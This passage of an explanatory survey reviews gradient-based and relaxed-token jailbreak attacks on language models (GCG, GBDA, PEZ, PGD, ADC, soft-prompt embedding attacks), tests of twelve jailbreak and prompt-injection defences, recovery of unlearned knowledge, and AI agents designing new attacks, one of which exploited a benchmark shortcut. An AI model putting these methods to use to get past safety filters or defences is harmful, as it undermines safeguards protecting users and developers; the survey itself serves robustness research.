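The results for Llama-2 are evidence that GCG often misses solutions. The attack succeeded on 56% of requests when it optimised a separate suffix for each one, yet a single shared suffix worked on 84% of requests it had never been optimised for. The two sets of requests were not identical, but they came from the same benchmark, so a working suffix almost certainly existed for many of the requests on which the individual searches failed.

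The success rates for requests also depend on how success is defined. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues' procedure, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Such a test can count harmless answers as successes. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), Cakar, Guan and Kehe optimised a shared suffix against Llama-2-7B-Chat for only 200 rounds. By the phrase test, the suffix succeeded on 76% of harmful requests, but two classifiers that judge the content of the answer found no harmful answers. Even without a suffix, the phrase test counted 39% of the model's answers as successes.

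GCG still succeeds under stricter judging, but less often. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found success rates of 91% on Vicuna and 40% on Llama-2, with a separate suffix for each request. The exact-string results don't depend on a judge, because the attack succeeds only if the model produces the string.

The results on those exact strings most clearly confirm Carlini and colleagues' conjecture, since GCG got both models to output most of them. Vicuna had seemed robust largely because earlier attacks were weak.

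However, GCG's success against some models does not mean that its failure against another shows robustness. Carlini and colleagues had asked that any stronger attack at least pass their brute-force test before researchers used it to measure robustness. GCG's success on Vicuna does not replace that test, and its Llama-2 results suggest that it would not get a perfect score.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

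By 2025, developers had published many defences for language models, often reporting that the attacks they tried almost never succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output. Others address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes for the user, such as an email.

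Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised protective prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

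Nasr and colleagues used four methods of attack:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a prompt, sees the defended model's response and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts its weights to favour what scored well.
- The search attack keeps a pool of promising prompts and has a language model write variations on them.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

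| Attack | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Search | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Search | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Search | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Search | PIGuard | 71% |
| Search | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

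The reinforcement-learning attack also got past Data Sentinel in every case, making the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy. The human competitors faced the same eight defences as the search attack and solved every challenge. On a selected subset of cases, search succeeded in 69% and the competitors in 100%. The competitors' figure combines the best results from hundreds of people, while the search figure is for one program.

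Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack on only one defence, where it came within two percentage points of reinforcement learning. The study therefore does not measure how much worse gradients are. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, which was rarely GCG. They describe current gradient attacks on text as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

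### Why gradients lead in vision but not in text

For attacks on image classifiers, the ranking is reversed. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs such as PGD on pixels break defences far more effectively than any person could. Part of the difference is that gradients are a better guide to changing pixels than to changing tokens, as the toy example illustrates. But people are also better at attacking text than images. They can present a forbidden task as a necessary step in a permitted one, and can predict from experience how a model will respond, whereas nobody can look at a photograph and guess which faint pattern of brightness changes will make a classifier mislabel it.

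Such a rewrite changes dozens of tokens at once. GCG would have to reach it one token at a time, and each intermediate prompt would have to be the best in its batch, even though most would be nonsense. A language model that proposes whole prompts can change as many tokens at once as a person can, which may be why search and reinforcement learning did well. These methods also need less access to the target. Model Armor, for instance, is a proprietary service, so an outside attacker can't compute its gradients.

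GCG's 256,000 forward passes are thus a poor estimate of the computation needed to attack a language model. That figure applies to one method of finding one kind of input, and a person may find another kind in a few attempts. Discreteness makes gradient-based search, the method that works best on images, computationally demanding and unreliable on text, but it doesn't hinder attackers who choose words for their meaning in the same way.

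Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They count a defence as secure if breaking it is computationally infeasible, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. None of the twelve defences came near the cryptographic standard.

### Recent evidence on position, size and reasoning

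Studies from 2026 show that results depend heavily on details of the search. GCG traditionally places its tokens at the end of the request. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested every possible insertion point in 50 requests, inserting five tokens and running 100 rounds of GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat each time. The end was not the best position in any of the 50 requests. Choosing positions by the model's attention to them raised success rates by 14% on average across several models and GCG variants.

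Eddoubi and colleagues compared placing adversarial tokens before and after the request on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. Putting them before the request raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral from 94% to 71%. An evaluation that uses only one position can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

In the same study, GCG with tokens after the request succeeded in 94% of cases on Mistral but only 11% on DeepSeek's chat model, although the two models are the same size. The low figure for DeepSeek is at least partly because GCG missed inputs that would have worked, even with full access to the model's weights. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried each suffix both before and after the request, suffixes optimised on DeepSeek worked on it in 12% of cases, while those optimised on Qwen2.5 worked on DeepSeek in 27%.

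Cakar and colleagues attacked Google's Gemma 3 models with a variant that optimises weighted mixtures of tokens, and found the larger models harder to attack. The success rate fell from 58% on the model with 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. The models have equally large vocabularies, so vocabulary size does not explain the trend. However, their safety training may have differed, the attack had limited computing time, and its success was measured with the loose phrase test. The attack may have failed on the largest model because that model is robust or because the search was too short.

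In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used HotFlip's token swaps, among other attacks, on models that rank search results or score the quality of answers. They tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, because a smaller search could make the models look more robust than they are.

Attacks can also succeed against larger models and models that reason before answering. *Claudini* (2026) compared more than 30 existing attacks, giving each the same computing budget. It reports that the best of them succeeded in 47.5% of cases on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that screens text for safety, and in 82% on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. Newly designed attacks reached 80% and 100%, respectively. The results for the two models come from different tasks, so they do not show whether size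 or reasoning makes attacks harder. Measuring the effect of reasoning would require attacking the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

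## Optimising relaxed tokens and rounding them to text

GCG has to test hundreds of candidates per round because it can only swap one token for another. A continuous relaxation replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of tokens, so the attacker can take small gradient steps, as with pixels, and turn the result into text afterwards.

### Mixtures of tokens

In a relaxed prompt, each position holds one weight for every token in the vocabulary. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

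e(p) = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + p_V W_V

If one token has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the mixture is that token's ordinary embedding. Any other mixture usually matches no token, but it still lies among the token embeddings, whereas soft prompt vectors can lie anywhere. The set of valid weight lists is the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, it is a triangle with a one-hot vector at each corner and the even mixture in the centre.

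A single step takes one forward and one backward pass and can change all the weights at every position, whereas a round of GCG changes only one token. But only the corners of the simplex correspond to text, and the optimisation may well end somewhere else.

### What rounding loses

Suppose a gradient step leaves one position with the token weights (0.7, 0.6, 0.1), which add up to 1.4. Simplex projection finds the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to 0. Subtracting 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 from each weight would make the third negative, so it becomes 0. The other two add up to 1.3, so each loses 0.15, and the result is (0.55, 0.45, 0). Rounding then keeps only the token with the largest weight, which gives (1, 0, 0).

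Rounding has discarded 45% of the mixture, and nothing in the optimisation showed that the first token would work alone. The toy loss used earlier to illustrate GCG, (u − 2)² + v², shows how much rounding can raise the loss. Suppose the three tokens have embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 0). The mixture lies at (1.8, 0), where the loss is 0.04, but the first token alone has a loss of 4. The best single token is the last one, with a loss of 1, but the projection gave it no weight.

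This drop in attack strength when actual tokens replace a continuous solution is called the discretisation error. In real attacks the mixture often covers far more than two tokens, and Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that plain rounding therefore made the loss rise sharply. Attacks that optimise embeddings directly have the same difficulty. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the distance from the optimised embedding to the nearest tokens often exceeds the error the attack can tolerate.

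### Sampling near-tokens: GBDA

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, which searches for a distribution over texts instead of a single text. Each position has one adjustable score Θⱼ for every token j. At every step, the attack adds random noise gⱼ to the scores and converts them to weights:

pⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

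This formula is called Gumbel-softmax because its noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one randomly chosen token, so the model receives something close to real text. The formula is still smooth, so the attacker can compute how each score affects the loss. After 100 steps, GBDA samples texts from the optimised token distribution and tries them on the model until one works. Some of these texts fail because the optimisation measured the loss on weighted mixtures of tokens.

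Guo and colleagues attacked text classifiers while penalising unnatural wording and changes of meaning. On a news-topic task, sampling up to 100 adversarial texts per article cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%. In about 2% of cases, a token changed when the text passed through the tokeniser again, because the same letters can be split into tokens in more than one way, but this hardly affected the results.

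GBDA did much worse against chat models, as the brute-force test and the first GCG experiments had shown. The attack had to make the model produce particular words, which is harder than making a classifier choose any wrong label. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) also points out that although a low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot, nothing forces the underlying distribution to settle on one token. If 20 positions each remain split between two tokens, GBDA can draw about a million different texts, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that any particular one works.

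Hu and colleagues point out another problem with computing weights from scores this way. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so the score barely changes once that weight is close to zero. This makes it hard to raise a token's weight again if the attack lowered it too early.

### Rounding before every model call: PEZ

PEZ avoids mixtures by showing the model only actual tokens. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed it to find text prompts for harmless tasks, adapting a technique for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position and repeats three operations:

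1. Replace each vector with the nearest token embedding.
2. Run the model on these tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient step to the original continuous vectors, not to the rounded ones.

The continuous vectors let small steps accumulate. If two tokens are one unit apart and each step moves 0.1 from one towards the other, a method that continues from the rounded point would return to the start every time. PEZ moves to 0.1, then 0.2, and rounds to the other token once it passes the halfway point.

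Wen and colleagues used PEZ to describe pictures in eight tokens each and gave the descriptions to an image generator. On a set of web images, the generated pictures scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. A specialised tool scored 0.707, but it used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of phrases.

PEZ computes every loss on real text, so its final prompt has no discretisation error. But it computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. Unlike GCG, it also follows that gradient without first testing candidate tokens.

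### PGD on relaxed tokens

Geisler and colleagues also used mixtures, but optimised the weights directly instead of computing them from scores. Their version of PGD takes a gradient step on the weights at every position, then applies the simplex projection from the example above. The projection sets small weights to exactly zero, which tends to leave fewer tokens in the mixture. The next gradient step can bring a token back by raising its weight above zero.

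An entropy projection then pushes the mixture further towards a single token. It uses the Gini index, 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), which is 0 for a one-hot vector and highest for an even mixture. The mixture (0.55, 0.45, 0) has an index of 0.495, almost the maximum of 0.5 for two tokens. Moving it directly away from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to about (0.82, 0.18, 0) lowers the index to 0.30. Rounding would then discard 18% of the mixture instead of 45%.

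The attack can also vary the length of the adversarial text. Each position i has a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the attack adds log mᵢ + log mⱼ to the score that determines the attention between positions i and j. If both numbers are 1, this adds nothing. As mᵢ approaches 0, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity and the other positions stop attending to position i. The attacker can therefore insert or remove a token gradually by changing mᵢ.

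After every step, the attack rounds a copy of the prompt and measures its loss, and at the end it returns the best rounded prompt. The optimisation normally continues from the unrounded mixture, so a bad rounding doesn't affect the next step.

Geisler and colleagues compared three attacks on Vicuna 7B, using 100 harmful requests and the loose phrase test of Zou and colleagues:

| Attack | Success rate at 60 seconds | Steps per second |
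|---|---|---|
| PGD on relaxed tokens | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

The 60 seconds are an average per prompt. PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel, and Geisler and colleagues divided the total time by 25, so a batch at the 60-second mark had been running for 25 minutes. This average is reasonable for attacking many prompts, but it does not mean that PGD breaks a single prompt within a minute.

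PGD's lead over GCG is also small, at four requests in a hundred. At the listed speed, GCG had completed only about 18 of the 500 rounds in a standard run by then, which suggests that Vicuna was an easy target under this test. Geisler and colleagues searched 128 settings for PGD but describe no such search for GCG. PGD's lead over GBDA is the clearer result, because both are relaxations and run at nearly the same speed. In tests that also covered two Falcon models, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time.

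The entropy projection and flexible length contributed little to this. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.092 without either, 0.085 with flexible length, and 0.078 with both. These differences were no larger than the statistical uncertainty. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

PGD did not eliminate the discretisation error. In an example on Falcon, it narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten, but not to one. Sometimes PGD ran for many steps before rounding produced a better prompt than the best so far. Geisler and colleagues concluded that effective prompts made of actual tokens are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

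### Narrowing the mixture as the attack improves

An attack that forces the weights towards single tokens too early loses the freedom that makes relaxation useful, while one that never does so may end with a mixture that rounds badly. The dense-to-sparse method of Hu and colleagues, called ADC, sets the pace by the attack's own progress. At each step it counts how many tokens of the target response the model still predicts wrongly, and allows each position to mix about

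S = exp(number of wrong predictions)

tokens. With ten errors, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three errors it is 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token. S need not be a whole number. At one error it is about 2.7, so in a 20-token prompt, 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and six keep two.

Hu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed limits on 520 harmful requests:

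| Tokens allowed at each position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The discretisation error can be severe on Llama-2. Allowing two tokens instead of one more than doubled the success rate, but allowing three reduced it to zero. A three-token limit barely lowered the success rate on Vicuna, so no fixed limit suited both models.

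ADC runs 16 searches from different random starting points, for up to 5,000 steps each. This takes at most about 240,000 forward passes, or 93% of the computation in a standard GCG run. Against Llama-2, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of the requests and GCG on 53.8%, based on the same classifier's scoring of the answers.

The ranking changed when Llama-2 had to output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded in 41.3% of those cases and ADC in 32.6%. Because ADC slows down once the loss is low, Hu and colleagues also tried running half as many relaxed searches and then, if none succeeded, 100 rounds of GCG from the best result. The combination succeeded in 75.4% of cases with two-thirds of GCG's computation. The relaxed search seems to be good at finding a promising region, and GCG at making the final changes.

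The combined attack also succeeded in 26.5% of cases on R2D2, a version of the chat model Zephyr trained to resist token-level attacks. GCG succeeded in none, while an attack in which a language model writes the prompts succeeded in 76.5%.

### Pulling vectors towards tokens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) optimise the embedding vectors directly instead of weights over the vocabulary. They add a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the average token embedding. Most token embeddings lie close to this average. The average is itself close to zero, so ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step, has much the same effect. At the end, the attack replaces each vector with the nearest token.

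The weight decay penalty keeps vectors in the region where tokens lie, but does not draw them towards any particular token. It still raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to 58.5% of requests against Vicuna, and from 33% to 40.5% against Llama-2.

Exponentiated gradient descent goes back to mixtures. In the version by Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, each step multiplies the weights instead of adding to them:

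p ← p · exp(−η∇L) / Z

η sets the step size, and dividing by Z makes the weights sum to 1. If the exponential doubles the first weight in (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and leaves the others unchanged, normalising gives about (0.67, 0.20, 0.13). The weights stay positive and sum to 1, so they need no simplex projection. But no weight reaches exactly zero, so the update does not by itself remove tokens from the mixture.

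An extra loss term, the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, pushes the mixtures towards actual tokens. It falls from 0.60 when the largest weight is 0.55 to 0.05 when that weight is 0.95. A second added term counteracts this by favouring evenly spread weights. Biswas and colleagues increase the strength of both terms a hundredfold during the attack, and on Llama-2 the combination made the mixtures much sharper.

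They also prove that the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero, if the model is smooth enough and the steps are small. The proof does not cover the variant used in their experiments, which adjusts its step sizes with the Adam optimiser. It also does not cover rounding, and a relaxed prompt that has converged can still round to useless text.

Both studies report success rates on 200 requests, judged by the same two models, and their figures for GCG and PGD on relaxed tokens are identical. Their results can therefore be set side by side:

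| Model | GCG | PGD on relaxed tokens | Exponentiated gradient descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46% | 60% | 67% |
| MPT | 43% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

Regularised relaxation scored highest on all five models, although the later study did not include it in its comparison. The figures are less reliable for comparing relaxations with GCG, because Chacko and colleagues ran every attack for 250 steps. A GCG step takes far more computation than a gradient step, but 250 steps is only half of GCG's standard run. It is also far fewer than the roughly 1,700 steps that PGD completed per prompt in the 60-second test. In addition, the PGD tested here is a reimplementation, since the original code was not public.

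### Relaxations and token searches with equal compute

*Claudini*, first published in March 2026, provides a more even comparison. It covers 33 existing methods and gives each 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack, enough for very roughly 290,000 forward passes on 25 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters. Each method optimises 15 tokens to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Because the targets are random, attacks can't benefit from tricks specific to jailbreaking, such as concentrating on the word "Sure". The score is the average loss over five models, and a loss of 0 would mean that a model was certain to produce the target.

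| Method | Type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with gradient scaling | Token search | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack | Token search | 3.26 |
| GCG | Token search | 4.43 |
| PGD on relaxed tokens | Relaxation | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 |
| ARCA | Token search | 7.11 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | Relaxation | 16.48 |

Among the published methods, the best token search reached a loss 1.21 (27%) lower than the best relaxation. Plain GCG and PGD on relaxed tokens performed almost equally, so PGD's speed advantage on Vicuna did not carry over to this task. Regularised relaxation came second to last, despite its high scores on harmful requests. This may be because an affirmative opening is a much easier target than ten random tokens. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank here does not mean a method is weak at the task it was designed for.

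The averages also obscure large differences between models. ADC had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, but its loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 8.62. Automatic tuning on Qwen alone reduced that to 5.24 but raised ADC's loss on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89. The best tuned token search averaged a loss of 2.51 across the five models.

The study then had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, design new attacks. The agent could read the code and results of the existing methods, write a new one, test it and try again. Its two best designs averaged 1.85, which is 43% below the best published method and 26% below the best tuned one. One of them, version 82, is a relaxation that combines ADC with the gradient scaling from I-GCG, which weakens the gradient along some of its paths back through the model. Another agent, based on Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination.

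Version 82 was also among the new attacks that succeeded in every case against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign. But the agent's best attacks against the safeguard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B were token searches. The agent had tried ADC early on and switched to other methods when they gave a lower loss. Neither relaxation nor token search is better on every model, and the agent's results suggest that the published relaxations had more room for improvement than their ranking implied.

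The benchmark also has known solutions, because the attacker controls more tokens than the target contains and can include the target in the prompt. Within eight attempts, an agent based on GPT-5.5 used this shortcut, starting its search from a copy of the target. Its loss on Qwen fell to 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG and 7.12 for PGD on relaxed tokens. *Claudini* excludes the shortcut from the main comparison because it does not improve the search. But the result shows that prompts with almost no loss existed where GCG and PGD ended with much higher losses.

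## Attacks on embedding vectors

An attacker who can pass vectors directly to the model does not need to convert them back into text, so there is no discretisation error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on open-weight models. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the input embeddings until the model begins its answer with a chosen opening.

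### An attack without a bound

Let e(x) be the ordinary embeddings of the user's request and E a block of n extra vectors placed after them. If t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target opening, the attacker tries to minimise

L(E) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | e(x), E)

This is the same loss as in GCG, but each vector in E can be any list of real numbers of the right length. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, update all the vectors at once:

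Eᵗ⁺¹ = Eᵗ − α · sign(∇L(Eᵗ))

The update is the gradient-sign step from image attacks, taken in the opposite direction because the attacker wants to make a chosen output more likely. Without the sign function, the attack took about ten times as many steps in the 2023 experiments.

Unlike PGD on pixels, the embedding attack has no perturbation limit ε and no projection step to enforce one. The attack leaves the request unchanged and is judged only by the model's answer, so the added vectors can take any values.

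A vector in E can equal any token embedding, so the lowest loss reachable with n free vectors is at most the lowest reachable with n tokens. If no soft prompt of that length worked, no suffix of that length would either, but a working soft prompt does not imply that a working text exists.

### Success rates and speed

Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on four models with 7 billion parameters, using 520 harmful requests. The models were Llama-2, Vicuna, a version of Mistral without chat training, and LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens conversations. Each attack ran for 200 steps, and they checked the model's answer every ten steps with the loose phrase test.

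| Model | Any checked step, 1 vector | Any checked step, 20 vectors | First step that triggers the opening, 1 vector | First step that triggers the opening, 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.4% | 100% | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| Vicuna | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.4% | 93.1% | 98.1% |

The rate for Llama-2 was 100% when a request counted as broken if any of about 20 answers passed the test, and 68.5% with one answer per request.

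The attack produced the target opening after nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. A full GCG run takes 256,000 forward passes, about 28,000 times as many, but this compares an average with a maximum. In the earlier speed test on Vicuna, GCG reached 83% after about 18 rounds, or 9,200 forward passes. By that measure, the embedding attack is about a thousand times faster.

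A single set of vectors can also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set on 130 requests and tested it on the other 390. On Llama-2, it succeeded for 98% to 100% of the test requests at one or more of the optimisation steps they checked. At the last step, the rate was 67% to 90%, depending on the number of vectors. Optimising for longer made the attack less successful, apparently because the vectors overfitted to the opening.

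Getting a model to produce the target opening is easier than getting a harmful answer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on the same requests in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* and counted a success only if two language models both judged the final answer harmful. The attack succeeded in 46% of cases on Vicuna, 49% on Llama-2 and 18% on each of two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The phrase test had given 83% on Llama-3.2. The original experiments may also have overstated success because Schwinn and colleagues describe generating each answer after the request, the vectors and the target opening. If the opening was already in place, it may itself have made a harmful answer more likely.

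### Recovering unlearned information

Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to test whether the knowledge was really gone. They tested several models, including a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. For this model, they wrote 55 questions about the books and optimised vectors to make it begin each response with an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer.

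The original Llama-2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6% correctly. Under attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly at least once. This figure uses a more lenient measure than the other two, because it covers 100 attack steps and also counts answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers. The best result using only the final layer was 25.5%.

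Much of the recovery came from asking repeatedly. Sampling 100 answers per question at a high temperature, without any attack, recovered 27.8%. The attack also raised the chance of success per attempt, from 3.6% for sampling to 9.7% for steps that triggered the opening. Combining the two methods recovered 38.2%.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models that had learned and then unlearned the TOFU benchmark's facts about fictional authors. The attack raised a score for word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0.26–0.28 to 0.49–0.54, although an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

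Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, object that soft prompts are too powerful to audit unlearning reliably. They optimised vectors until a model produced a given TOFU answer and counted how many it took. A Llama-2 model that had never seen the data needed 3.07 vectors on average, one trained on it needed 2.95, and seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The vectors could even make a model output strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised.

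Their attack used the answer itself as the target, so the vectors could supply the answer to the model. Schwinn and colleagues used openings that did not contain the answers, so a correct reply is still some evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. The objection is decisive only for audits that supply the text they are meant to find.

### How far from real tokens the vectors must go

Unbounded vectors might work only because they lie in regions that no text can reach, in which case embedding attacks would reveal little about how a model treats ordinary input. In *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) limited the vectors' range. They left out the request and optimised the whole input to make the model begin its response with a target opening. After each step, they clipped every coordinate to within α standard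 deviations of its mean over the vocabulary.

With 40 vectors and α = 5, this clipping raised the success rate on a LLaMA model after 1,000 steps from 62% to 83%. The unclipped attack had started to produce repetitive text. With a single vector, the same limit cut success from 88% to 8%, and the attack recovered only when α was much larger. A single vector evidently has to be more extreme than the vectors in a longer prompt.

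The limit is looser than it sounds because it is centred on the average of all tokens, not on any particular one. If σ_d is the standard deviation in coordinate d, a typical token is √(Σσ_d²) from the average. A corner of the permitted box is α times as far away, so with α = 5 a vector could be five times as far from the average as a typical token.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* includes an attack closer to PGD on pixels. The attack changes the embeddings of the request itself and keeps every coordinate within ε of its original value, with ε chosen from a range of 0.001 to 0.02. On requests from the HarmBench benchmark that each model had otherwise refused, ten steps of the attack succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 49% on Llama-2 and 72% on Qwen2.5-3B.

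The unbounded attack may not have moved the embeddings much further by the time it first worked. Schwinn and colleagues started from the embeddings of exclamation marks and used a step size of 0.001, so nine steps could change a coordinate by at most 0.009. How small that change is depends on how far apart a model's token embeddings are, since embeddings have no fixed range like pixel brightness.

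Li and colleagues also changed the embeddings of the request itself, with a penalty on the squared distance from the originals. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this because they expected it to spoil the text of the answer. By the two-judge test, the changed prompts succeeded in 72% to 79% of cases on four models, compared with 18% to 49% for appended vectors on the same models. The advantage may come more from repeated attempts than from changing the request's own embeddings. The new attack made up to four attempts per request, each with a different target. After the first attempt, it had passed the phrase test on 22% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 41% for appended vectors.

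When Li and colleagues replaced each adapted vector with the most similar token, they always got the original prompt back. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, found the same when they optimised embeddings to make answers safer instead. The optimisation can therefore succeed even when each vector still resembles its original token more than any other.

But decoding to the original token is a weak test of closeness. Li and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which ignores length. If an attacker moves an embedding by its own length, at right angles to its original direction, its cosine with the original token is still 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The moved embedding will probably still decode to that token, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

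Rounding such a prompt to text restores the original request, which the model usually refuses. The discretisation error then removes the entire attack, however close the vectors were to the token embeddings.

The attacker may not even need to optimise. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the embeddings of 100 harmful requests and drew new noise until an answer was harmful. This worked for every request on all six models. Two of the models already complied without noise at least once in 20 tries with 97% and 99% of requests. The noise made a much larger difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with 8% of requests without it and 100% with it. Appended soft prompts reached 58% on the same model.

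Random noise does much less damage to image classifiers, but the test here favoured the attacker. Each request got 20 or more draws of noise, and an answer counted as a success even if it supplied only part of what was requested.

### Who can submit vectors

Anyone with a model's weights can feed it arbitrary vectors, but vectors optimised for one model do not transfer directly to another because each model has its own embedding space. This does not rule out converting them into text that works on other models.

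A service that accepted embeddings as input would also be vulnerable, even if it kept its weights secret. The noise attack needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. Saglam and Kalogerias also worked without the model's gradients. They added small random changes to the embeddings, had a moderation service score the resulting answers for harm, and moved the embeddings in the direction that lowered the score. On five models, this removed nearly every answer that the service had flagged, typically within two steps. An attacker could presumably use the same method to raise the score. Both studies used open-weight models, so they show what an embedding interface would make possible but not whether any company offers one.

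An obvious objection to treating embedding attacks as a threat from people who hold the weights is that they could simply fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations succeeded 88.8% of the time. One set of vectors matched that rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory and no harmful examples.

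These savings are small because fine-tuning already took few resources. Holders of the weights can also edit the model directly. In the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, removing the internal direction associated with refusal succeeded on 94% of requests on average and disabling selected neurons on 91%, compared with 81% for soft prompts. The objection is therefore largely right for open-weight models, where embedding attacks add little to what a determined person can already do. It does not apply to a service that accepts embeddings but does not allow fine-tuning. Developers can also still use embedding attacks to find failures quickly in an unmodified model, or to train against those failures.

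### Predicting the success of text attacks

Embedding attacks are faster to run than text attacks, so developers could test with them instead if both exploited the same weaknesses. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined how well fast measures predict a model's robustness to text attacks. They combined six text attacks, including GCG, human-written templates and prompts written by a language model. With these, they tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests on 33 open models, more than 7 million attempts in total. They counted a request as broken if any of its prompts worked.

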